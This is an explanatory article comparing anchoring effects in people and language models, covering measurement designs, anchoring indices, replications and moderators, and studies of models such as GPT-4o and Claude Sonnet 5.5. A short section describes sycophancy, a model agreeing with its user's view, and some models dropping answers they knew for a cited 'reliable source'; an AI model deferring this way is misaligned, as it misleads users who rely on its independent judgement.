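# Anchoring in people and in language models: how far the effects match, and whether human debiasing methods work on models

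## What are anchoring and cue effects, and how are they measured?

Anchoring is the drift of a person's numerical estimate towards a number they have just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it under that name in 1974, and it is now a standard finding about human judgement. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to behave similarly. A number, a suggested answer or an opinion in the text a model receives often shifts its answer. Finding out how similar the effects are requires measuring both in the same way, which is difficult.

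The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated various percentages, including the share of United Nations members that were African countries. For each question, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether that number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

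An anchor is a number presented before or with a question, towards which the answer may move. The number on the wheel is an irrelevant anchor, since a wheel of fortune gives no information about the United Nations, and the participants had watched it spin. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, but later psychologists have disputed this explanation.

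### Two ways of presenting the number

The wheel experiment is the pattern for what psychologists call the two-step design, in which people first judge whether a quantity is higher or lower than X and then estimate it. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this design into a measuring procedure. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities without any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers to each question became the low and high anchors, so both numbers were extreme but still within the range of what some people believed. Other people then went through the two steps with these anchors. A textbook chapter on classroom demonstrations, *Anchoring effect*, uses a slightly different rule that sets the anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean.

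The higher-or-lower question makes people treat the number as a possible answer, so it cannot show whether the number would matter if they weren't asked to consider it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tried to remove that step. In its first study, 116 students took part in a mock quiz show, and those in the anchor groups drew a slip that always bore the number 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with something unrelated, the number of physicians in the local phone book. All of them then estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, which was 159 at the time. The slip raised estimates among students who knew little about the subject, whichever comparison they had made, but not among those who knew more.

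Their second study, with 549 students, comes closer to a pure one-step design, in which an unrelated number simply precedes the question. The students copied an identification number between 1928 and 1935 onto a questionnaire and later estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. One group only checked the colour of the ink in which the number was written. Another said whether the identification number was higher or lower than the number of physicians, as in the two-step design. The effect was small in the ink group (a correlation of 0.16) and large in the comparison group (0.48). The size of the effect therefore depends in good part on the design, apart from any differences between judges.

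Surveys of scientists provide similar evidence. Lutz Bornmann, Christian Ganser and a colleague asked researchers to type in an access code and then rate the quality of a paper, and found no sign that the code affected the ratings. In a follow-up, *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, Bornmann and Ganser (2025) first asked respondents whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than the code. Among 12,041 respondents, divided between several conditions, the code had a small but statistically significant effect. The added comparison is a likely reason for the change, but this isn't proven because the surveys also differed in other ways.

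Both designs can be used with language models almost word for word. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, allowing only a one-word answer, and then asked for the number itself. For the one-step design, they placed an unrelated sentence, such as one saying that a slot machine had stopped on 114, before a question about the weight of a pelican.

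### Putting a figure on the movement

The usual measure for the two-step design is the anchoring index, which sets the gap between the estimates against the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference. An index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the anchor they were given. Experiments with people usually give values between about 0.3 and 0.6. The index can also be above 1 or below 0, and a negative value means that the high anchor produced the lower estimates.

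The index does not show how much each anchor moved the estimates. Measuring that requires an estimate from people who saw no number. If, for illustration, such a group had put the African share at 30 per cent, the anchor of 65 would have moved the median 15 points out of a possible 35 (0.43), and the anchor of 10 would have moved it 5 points out of a possible 20 (0.25).

The index also depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the anchors, because that distance is its denominator. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) gave high and low hints to players of a phone prediction game. They found that wider gaps between the hints produced wider gaps between the answers only up to a point, after which the effect levelled off. Beyond that point the index must fall as the hints move further apart, even though the gap between the answers stays the same. Two studies with differently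 spaced anchors can therefore report different indices for equally suggestible people.

Research on advice has a measure of its own. There a person answers first, then learns what an adviser thinks, and then answers again:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (adviser's answer − first answer)

If somebody first says 40, hears 60 from an adviser and settles on 46, the weight of advice is (46 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a score of 0, splitting the difference gives 0.5, and adopting the advice entirely gives 1. The formula fails when the advice matches the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. The calculation is the same as the single-anchor one above, except that it uses one person's first answer instead of a group's. However, a person who takes advice has already committed to a figure, and most participants in anchoring experiments have not,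 so the same score does not mean the same thing on both measures.

The ordinary index needs a further adjustment for quantities that span orders of magnitude, because large numbers dominate it. Suppose people without an anchor answer 10,000, while one group sees an anchor of 100 and another sees an anchor of 1,000,000. If each group's median moves by a factor of ten, to 1,000 and 100,000, both groups have moved halfway to their anchors in terms of ratios, but the index is 99,000 ÷ 999,900, or about 0.10. If the low anchor had no effect, leaving that group's median at 10,000, the index would still be 0.09.

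Taking logarithms solves this, because equal ratios become equal distances. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses this version for language models:

logarithmic index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

In the example, the logarithmic measure correctly gives 0.5 when both groups move and 0.25 when only one does. It works only for positive quantities, because a negative value, such as a temperature below zero, has no logarithm. Wilson and colleagues also analysed the logarithms of their participants' answers, because the raw estimates were heavily skewed.

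Anchoring is movement towards the anchor, but some measures used on language models also count movement away from it. For the one-step design, Huang and colleagues compute a relative error, which is the size of the difference between the answers with and without the stray number, divided by the answer without it. If a model estimates a pelican's weight at 10 kilograms, and at 12 after the sentence about the slot machine, the relative error is 0.2. An answer of 8 kilograms would also give 0.2, although it is further from the stray number, 114, than the original answer was. Huang and colleagues also take the absolute value of the anchoring index, which makes a reversed effect look like an ordinary one. They count a question as anchored only if the difference is statistically significant, which guards against chance variation but not against movement in the wrong direction.

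### What is different about testing a language model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To produce an answer, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model calculates these probabilities from its context, which consists of the instructions, the question, anything earlier in the conversation, and the part of the answer already written. In a two-step test, the context for the second question therefore includes the exact text of the anchor and of the model's own reply of "higher" or "lower".

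Jhang put every question in a separate call with nothing carried over from earlier calls, so the same model could answer with the high anchor, with the low anchor and with no anchor. A person would remember the first round, so psychologists have to compare different groups.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Huang and colleagues therefore usually drew 100 answers per question for each anchor and took the median, much as one would with 100 participants. The comparison is imperfect because people differ in what they know, whereas the samples all come from one model that keeps no memory of its earlier answers. Small changes in procedure also affect the results a great deal. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the instructions, the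 distance of the anchor and how it was presented, among other things. The anchoring indices ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a single figure for anchoring in language models means little without a description of the set-up that produced it.

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Post-training is the further training that makes it follow instructions and please or help its users. This training might also teach a model to go along with whatever a prompt suggests, which researchers can check by testing the model before and after. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 estimation questions. Owusu and Feldman (2026), who also used Qwen and Llama models, found that the more confident a model is in its answer, the less an irrelevant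 number moves it, whether or not the answer is right. They also found that post-training changes the strength of this link.

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps also become part of the context. A model may therefore explicitly evaluate an anchor and reject it, or use it as the starting point for a calculation.

Prior knowledge can also complicate the measurement of anchoring in models. People asked about the United Nations in 1974 had to guess, but a current model may have learned the answer. In Jhang's study, a preliminary round showed that three of the six model configurations had already learned so many of the answers that the anchoring results could no longer count as formal tests. An index near 0 may then reflect learned answers rather than resistance to anchors. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking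 about invented quantities, whose values cannot appear in any training text.

### Numbers, sources and opinions

A cue is anything in a prompt that points to an answer without proving it, such as a suggested answer, an opinion, or the score an earlier judge gave the same essay. An anchor is one kind of cue. Deference is how far an answer moves towards a cue, compared with the answer given without it. When the answer is a choice rather than a number, researchers can count how often it switches to the option the cue favours.

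Whether deference is a mistake depends on the cue. People should not move their estimates towards a number from a wheel of fortune, but it can be reasonable to move towards an informative anchor, one presented as coming from a source that might know. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an earlier experiment in which estate agents valued a house after seeing its listing price. The agents had reason to let the price influence them, as it did, because owners do not choose listing prices at random.

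To separate the effect of a number from trust in its source, Jhang gave models identical numbers, described once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The difference between the two indices shows how much the description matters. A model with an index of 0.05 for the random number and 0.40 for the supposedly reliable one would be sensibly giving more weight to the reliable source, while an index of 0.40 for both would mean the source made no difference.

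People may agree with someone's opinion for reasons that have little to do with the quantity, such as politeness or respect for rank. Yasseri and Reher compared factual hints with opinions in their prediction game. For most questions the hint was a true figure, such as a share's highest or lowest price on a day the week before. For twelve others it was a made-up forecast attributed to a named member of the game's staff, such as "Sally". The forecasts moved the players' answers more than the facts did, though the two kinds of hint were used on different questions. Cues that seem more informative do not always have a larger effect. In Bornmann and Ganser's survey, the random access code had a small effect on the ratings, while the citation count, which could have been informative about a paper, had hardly any.

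With language models, the opinion that matters most is the user's. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user holds or seems to hold. It is one form of deference, but a model can also defer to a cue without agreeing with anyone, as when it raises its estimate of a pelican's weight after reading about a slot machine. A model that changes its answer in the user's favour is not always being sycophantic, because users are sometimes right and the model should then change its answer.

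The most direct way to compare people and models is by how far the same cue moves each of them on the same measure. Similar averages could still arise in different ways, so it also matters whether the same conditions, such as knowledge of the subject or a more believable source, strengthen or weaken the effect in both. How long the effect lasts is the hardest to compare, because a person remembers an anchor afterwards, while a model keeps it only as long as it stays in the context.

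## How large is anchoring in people, and what changes it?

The usual human benchmark for the anchoring index is 0.49, the median in Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 experiment. They asked 156 psychology students at Berkeley to estimate fifteen quantities. Some students saw no anchor, and the rest saw a low or high one before each estimate. The low anchors were lower, and the high anchors higher, than most students would have guessed on their own. The low-anchor and high-anchor estimates were still about half as far apart as the anchors themselves.

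One of the questions was about the length of the Mississippi. According to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after the low anchor of 70, and 1,500 miles after the high anchor of 2,000. The index for this question is therefore 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or 0.62.

High anchors had more influence than low ones across the fifteen questions, but this comparison depends on the scale. On the Mississippi question, the high anchor moved the median estimate by 700 miles and the low anchor moved it by 500. As a share of the distance to the anchor, the low anchor's effect was larger (0.68 against 0.58). If that share is calculated on a logarithmic scale, the high anchor's effect is larger (0.69 against 0.40). Lengths and populations cannot fall below zero, so in raw units estimates have less room to fall than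 to rise.

### Replications and meta-analyses

Most later studies instead report the effect as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' mean estimates divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely estimates vary within a group. A gap of 20 points gives a d of 2 if the standard deviation is 10, and 0.5 if it is 40. The anchoring index would be the same in both cases, so converting one figure into the other requires knowing both the anchors and the standard deviation.

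Klein, Ratliff and colleagues put four of the Berkeley questions to more than 5,000 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The study was part of Many Labs, a project in which dozens of research teams ran the same set of classic experiments. Every sample showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction on all four questions. The d was 2.42 for the number of babies born per day in the United States, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest, 1.79 for the population of Chicago and 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between countries. In the original experiment, the average d was 0.93 across all fifteen questions.

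Klein and colleagues replaced the higher-or-lower question with a true statement, for example that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet. This gives participants real information because it rules out every answer on the wrong side of the limit, and it may also raise d by narrowing the spread of estimates. The original d also came from correlations in a different design. For these reasons, the replication does not show that anchoring is stronger than the original experiment suggested. In the LessWrong discussion's comparison of raw estimates, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups is smaller than in 1995 on all four questions. The replication is very good evidence that such numbers move people's estimates, but much weaker evidence of how far estimates would move without the added information.

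*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the most recent large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), is a better guide to the average. It covers 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one, and puts the average at a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples. If estimates followed a bell curve, about 80 per cent of people shown the high anchor would answer above the average for people shown the low one.

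Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, which inflates any average of published results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* describes this publication bias as extensive, but the effect remains large after correction. An earlier preprint of the same analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported that correction reduced the effect only slightly. Nearly 94 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average of 0.825 is a poor forecast for any particular experiment.

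Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, used a different approach to study publication bias. They collected raw data, including unpublished data. The dataset contains 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people, from 96 studies with 412 questions. The anchoring effect did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between studies that had registered their plans in advance and those that had not. This is somewhat at odds with the meta-analysis. One possible reason is that the dataset depends on researchers who were willing to share their data, whose studies may be better than average.

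### Knowledge and expertise

Meta-analyses estimate the average size of anchoring more reliably than they identify what strengthens or weakens it. The studies they compare differ in many ways at once, so a condition may look important only because it tends to occur alongside something else that affects anchoring. To address this, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested several conditions directly in a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people. It first appeared as part of the preprint, so the two are not independent.

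Knowledge of the subject usually reduces the effect, as it did among the students in Wilson and colleagues' mock quiz show. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, found the same pattern in four studies. In one, participants from the United States and India tended to show less anchoring on questions about their own country than on questions about the other. In another, the researchers gave people information about the subject beforehand, and anchoring fell. This result matters most because it suggests that knowledge itself reduces anchoring, rather than some other trait of knowledgeable people. In the metastudy, too, people who thought they knew more showed less anchoring.

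Anchoring seems to be larger when people are less certain of the answer. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, their review of earlier research, Chapman and Johnson (2000) describe an experiment by Quattrone and colleagues in which anchoring was larger on questions where people thought a wide range of answers plausible. The Many Labs results fit this, since the effect was largest for the number of births per day, about which most people have no idea, and smallest for the distance between two famous cities. According to the LessWrong discussion, a perfectly rational person would behave similarly if they thought the anchor was informative, because new evidence shifts a vague belief more than a firm one.

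Knowing more does not always reduce anchoring. In *What have I just done?*, anchors moved people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgements of other people's, although they presumably knew more about their own. People can also know a field well without knowing the number they are asked for. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study in which trial judges considered a demand for a prison sentence of either 34 or 12 months. The demand came from somebody without legal expertise, yet the judges who saw the higher figure gave sentences almost eight months longer. That is an anchoring index of about 0.36, not far below the students' 0.49.

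In Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment, the listing price of a house also moved the valuations of experienced estate agents about as much as those of students. One plausible explanation for the results with both judges and agents is that their tasks have no answer they could recall. A judge may know the law thoroughly and still have no specific sentence length in mind.

### Extreme anchors

An anchor can have an effect even when it is implausible. Chapman and Johnson describe a study by Strack and Mussweiler that asked when Einstein first visited the United States. The absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 had as large an effect as the plausible anchors 1905 and 1939. In Chapman and Johnson's own experiments, people considered an amount of money before setting a selling price for a lottery ticket. Amounts above the top prize still influenced their prices, as did amounts up to 28 times the ticket's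 expected value, although the most extreme anchors moved prices by a smaller proportion.

Whether more extreme anchors have a stronger effect depends on the measure. They produced larger effects in the metastudy, but the anchoring index, which divides the shift in estimates by the gap between the anchors, can still fall, as the levelling-off in Yasseri and Reher's prediction game implies. The two absurd years for Einstein's visit are 777 years apart and the two plausible ones 34, so if both pairs shifted the estimates by the same number of years, the index for the absurd pair would be about 23 times smaller.

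### Relevance, random numbers and numbers met in passing

An anchor works best when it could itself be an answer to the question. In an experiment summarised by Chapman and Johnson, Kahneman and Knetsch asked some people in Toronto whether they would pay 25 dollars to clean up some lakes, and others whether they would pay 200. One group then estimated how much the average resident would contribute, and its mean answers were 14 dollars after the low anchor and 36 after the high one. Another group estimated what percentage of residents would pay 100 dollars, and its answers, 24 and 29 per cent, did not differ reliably. Even an anchor in the same unit as the answer can have less effect if it describes a different dimension. When Strack and Mussweiler asked about the height of the Brandenburg Gate, an anchor in metres had less effect when presented as the gate's width than when presented as its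 height.

The evidence on irrelevant anchors is less consistent. An older review, which Bornmann and Ganser quote, concluded that they have about as much effect as informative ones, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that random numbers have a reduced effect or even none. The metastudy also found less anchoring when the anchor was less diagnostic (less informative about the answer). Because it tested this directly, its finding deserves more weight than the older review's conclusion.

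Random numbers have affected how much people offer for products in some experiments but not in others. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered much more. According to the LessWrong discussion of later attempts, a Swedish experiment in 2010 had fairly similar results, but two others, published in 2012 and 2020, found no effect. In both of those, the anchor came from dice that participants could see were random.

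Visible randomness may explain the difference, but the two failed experiments also asked for selling prices instead of buying prices, and people did anchor on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune after watching it spin. Asking participants what they think of the anchor has not settled the question. People who considered a random anchor informative were more influenced by it in one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments and less influenced in another. In both experiments, people who considered it uninformative still anchored.

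Anchoring is weakest with incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see in passing and never compare with the answer. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that people's sales forecasts for a phone differed depending on whether it was called P17 or P97. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the study with a much larger sample and found no effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found reduced or absent effects for incidental anchors overall. People seem to pay too little attention to these numbers for them to have much effect. Wilson and colleagues raised people's estimates of cancer incidence by first having them do five pages of sums with large numbers, but one page was not enough.

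The two-step design replicates very well, especially when the number looks like a possible answer, but its results shouldn't be taken as typical of every number people happen to see.

### Incentives, ability and personality

Paying people to be accurate mostly doesn't reduce anchoring, which suggests that carelessness isn't its main cause. Payment made no difference in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment or in an unpublished one by Chapman and Johnson. When Wilson and colleagues offered a prize for accuracy, participants said that the anchor had influenced them less, but its effect was just as large. Wright and Anderson, who also posted people's scores in public, found a reduction that fell just short of statistical significance.

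*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds smaller effects in studies with incentives. But those studies may differ from the rest in other ways, and incentives had little or no effect when the metastudy tested them directly. Only 694 of the 21,359 people in the Open Anchoring Quest data received payment for good estimates. On the present evidence, financial incentives reduce anchoring slightly at best.

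Several early studies linked how strongly people anchor to their intelligence or personality, but the links have not held up. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found average relationships of about zero with cognitive ability, self-control, the habit of checking one's first intuition, and the "Big Five" personality traits. In Yasseri and Reher's game, gender, past performance and level of engagement made no difference to how far players followed the hints.

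The title of the paper by Röseler and colleagues points to a deeper problem. A measure is reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time, and most measures of individual anchoring have very low reliability. Somebody who follows the anchor closely on one question may ignore it on the next. This limits any correlation that a study could find:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the anchoring measure)

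If intelligence and anchoring had a true correlation of 0.5, and the reliabilities were 0.8 for the intelligence test and 0.1 for the anchoring measure, the observed correlation would be only 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.14. A small study would probably miss a correlation that weak, and any strong link it reported would probably be wrong. The near-zero averages mean there is currently no good evidence that susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, but they do not prove that all people are equally suggestible, because an unreliable measure can hide a real link.

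### Scientists rating papers

Bornmann and Ganser's survey found anchoring outside the laboratory, among people judging something they knew. Scientists used a scale from 1 to 100 to rate papers they had cited in their own work, and their access codes for the survey were random numbers from 1 to 99. Ratings of the same paper rose by about one point for every ten-point increase in the code, or by 0.7 points if the invitation had revealed that the code would serve as an anchor.

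These slopes can be read as anchoring indices of about 0.10 and 0.07, a fifth or less of the Berkeley figure. The effect looks larger in terms of d, because a code of 90 instead of 10 would raise a rating by nearly 8 points, just under half the standard deviation of 16.9. The codes were random, so they must have caused the difference. Its exact size is less certain, because fewer than 3 per cent of the scientists who received an invitation took part.

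Scientists who knew the paper well followed the code as much as those who barely remembered it, although the laboratory studies suggest that knowledge reduces anchoring. When the invitation had revealed the code's purpose, the effect was stronger for papers close to the respondent's own field than for distant ones, the opposite of what Bornmann and Ganser had expected. That result only just reached statistical significance, and they had tested many relationships, so it may be due to chance.

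The lack of a clear effect from citation counts is also weaker evidence against anchoring than it seems. Bornmann and Ganser compared ratings of the same paper from respondents who saw its citation count for either its first three or its first five years. These two counts are often close, so even anchored ratings would differ little. When the comparison included different papers, ratings were 0.3 to 0.5 points higher with ten more citations, but better papers probably attract both more citations and higher ratings.

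The evidence for the different conditions varies in quality:

| Condition | Change in anchoring | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledge of the quantity | Weaker | Varies by question | Good, including an experiment that supplied knowledge; some exceptions |
| Professional expertise | Little or none | Index about 0.36 among trial judges | Moderate; few professions |
| More extreme anchor | Larger shift, but often a smaller share of the distance | Levels off | Good |
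| Anchor measures something else | Weaker | Sometimes no effect | Good |
| Random or less informative anchor | Weaker | From a clear effect to none | Good on direction, mixed on size |
| Number met in passing | Much weaker | Close to zero | Good; a large replication failed |
| Payment for accuracy | Slightly weaker, if at all | Close to zero | Moderate; meta-analysis and direct test differ |
| Cognitive ability and personality | No clear change | About zero on average | Weak, because individual measures are unreliable |

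## How large is anchoring in language models, and can the figures be compared with human ones?

The average anchoring index of language models from 2024 and 2025 is roughly 0.3 to 0.6, close to what psychologists usually find in people. The resemblance may be superficial. One model's estimates did not move toward the anchor at all on questions it could already answer, but moved almost all the way to it when the quantity was made up. Averaging over both kinds of question would give a figure close to the human one, even if people's answers don't split this way.

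### Averages close to the human figure

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on 60 two-step and 40 one-step questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators tried to keep only those whose answers the models did not already know. The questions covered both facts and subjective decisions.

| Model | Anchoring index (two-step) | Two-step questions counted as anchored | One-step questions counted as anchored |
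|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

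With both designs combined, the share of anchored questions ranges from 22 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 61 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two reasoning models have the lowest indices, and very small models have some of the highest. All eleven models are now old, and developers have replaced even the newest, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which came out in the first half of 2025.

Huang and colleagues put the human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models anchor at least as strongly as people. Their figures support this only weakly. Six of the eleven models reach 0.4, and only four exceed the Berkeley median of 0.49. The software could not extract a number from some of those four models' answers, and for three of them these failures made up at least a tenth of the results.

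How Huang and colleagues calculate the index also affects the comparison. Because they use absolute values, two questions with indices of 0.3 and −0.3 average 0.3 instead of 0. This makes anchoring look stronger, especially in models whose answers vary a lot by chance. They also count any index above 1 as 1, which pulls the average down. Without the results for each question, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

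The share of anchored questions is even harder to compare. A two-step question counts as anchored if its index is above 0.4 and the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers is statistically significant. Significance depends on the number of answers, and a researcher can draw as many from a model as the budget allows. To be significant, the difference must be about 0.52 standard deviations with 30 answers per anchor, 0.28 with 100, and 0.09 with 1,000. Huang and colleagues drew 100 answers from most models but only 30 from Qwen3 on the two-step questions, which made it harder for a question to count as anchored for that model.

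They also discarded the highest and lowest 15 per cent of answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, this cuts the standard deviation by more than two fifths, so smaller gaps become significant. The threshold of 0.4 is therefore the stricter part of the rule for a model that gives nearly the same answer each time. The fifteen Berkeley questions had a median index of 0.49, so more than half of them would meet that threshold. Only three of the eleven models show anchoring on at least half of the questions.

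The one-step figures have a different weakness. The relative error averages the size of the differences between individual answers, so a model with erratic answers scores high even if the stray number has no effect. The significance test removes questions without a consistent shift, but a small shift in an erratic model can still pass. This may partly explain why the two smallest models have the highest shares.

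### Known and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on two sets of questions. One set covered general knowledge, whose answers the model could know, and the other covered invented commodities, for which no correct answer exists. Bose asked each set under six conditions, with 150 to 160 results in each. The prompt either named the anchoring experiment or presented the questions as a routine task, and it gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none.

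On general knowledge, the median index was 0.000 in all six conditions. On invented items it was between 0.90 and 1.01, which means that the model more or less repeated the anchor. Neither result resembles the human median of 0.49, but their average does. If a test contains only questions with an index of 0 or 1, then:

average index = (share of questions at 0 × 0) + (share of questions at 1 × 1) = share of questions at 1

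A model that scores 0 on half the questions and 1 on the other half averages 0.5. Bose's figures for the model without a personality or a named experiment are 0.000 and 0.951, and an equal mix of the two averages about 0.48. A judge who moved halfway towards every anchor would get nearly the same score.

Huang and colleagues' results could contain such a mixture. If every index were 0 or 1, the average index would equal the share of anchored questions. The two figures are close for most of their models, including GPT-4o-mini (0.48 and 48 per cent) and Qwen3 (0.32 and 33 per cent). This is only weak evidence of a mixture, because many other distributions would produce similar pairs.

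Bose points out that using the anchor may be rational when a question concerns a commodity that does not exist, because the anchor is then the only information available. In 3 to 4 per cent of cases with invented items, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and answered with a number many orders of magnitude higher. Bose took the human figure from the older literature and did not test people on the invented items. They might also have stayed close to the only number available.

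Bose concludes that the model lacks the partial reliance on anchors that people show when they know something about a subject. But the human index comes from group medians, which can hide a mixture of people just as an average can hide a mixture of questions. Suppose that people's estimates without an anchor follow a bell curve, and that the high anchor is at the 85th percentile, as in Jacowitz and Kahneman's procedure. Now suppose that 28 per cent of people repeat the anchor and everyone else ignores it. The steps are:

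1. The 72 per cent who ignore the anchor must supply all the answers below the new median, which make up half of the group.
2. The new median is therefore where the original estimates reach 0.50 ÷ 0.72 = 0.69, or the 69th percentile.
3. On a bell curve, the 69th percentile is 0.51 standard deviations above the middle, and the 85th percentile is 1.04 above it.
4. The median has moved 0.51 ÷ 1.04 = 0.49 of the way to the anchor.

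The low anchor gives the same result by symmetry. So an index of 0.49 could come from a group in which nearly three quarters of people were not anchored at all.

Some of the human evidence fits a mixture of answers that follow the anchor and answers that ignore it. In Wilson and colleagues' mock quiz show, the anchor affected the estimates of students who knew little about the subject but not of those who knew more, and Röseler and colleagues found that people who follow one anchor may ignore the next. In the two-step design, people are unlikely to repeat the anchor exactly, because someone who has just said that a quantity is higher than the anchor would contradict themselves, but they could still answer close to it. Individual estimates are needed to settle the question. A cluster near the anchor would suggest a mixture, while a shift of the whole distribution would suggest that most people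 move part of the way. Bose proposes a corresponding test for models, using questions about which they have different amounts of knowledge, but has not yet run it.

### Current models know too many of the answers

Jhang provides figures for more recent models. Jhang replaced 24 of the 60 two-step questions from Huang and colleagues, mostly because they had no factual answer, then used ten questions in a pilot and 50 in the main experiment. The high and low anchors were the true answer multiplied and divided by 1.5. The table gives the logarithmic index when the model had to give a single estimate, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The first column shows how many of the pilot estimates without an anchor counted as known answers.

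| Model and setting | Known answers in pilot | Index, random number | Index, "reliable source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
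| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The strongest models score far below people on random numbers, and the logarithmic scale does not explain the gap. On the Berkeley question about the Mississippi, switching to a logarithmic scale lowers people's index from 0.62 to 0.48, which is still far above the models' 0.04.

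Known answers are a more serious problem. If a model never abandons an answer it knows, the anchor can affect only the remaining questions:

overall index = share of unknown answers × index on unknown answers

When 80 per cent of the answers are known, even an index of 0.5 on the rest would give an overall index of only 0.10. Jhang therefore left GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the formal tests. Jhang did test Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found no statistically significant anchoring on random numbers. But 70 per cent of its pilot answers were known, so the upper end of its interval, 0.10, would correspond to an index of about 0.32 on unknown answers, which is not far below the human range.

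The results for the supposedly reliable source suggest that an anchor can sway a model even when it knows the answer. If GPT-6.1 Sol had fully adopted the anchor on every question it didn't know and ignored it on the rest, its index would have been 0.20. Its actual index was 0.43, so it probably moved away from some answers it could have given correctly. On the same questions, it did not move towards numbers described as random, which makes its low index for those numbers better evidence of real resistance. However, the estimate of what it knew comes from only ten pilot questions.

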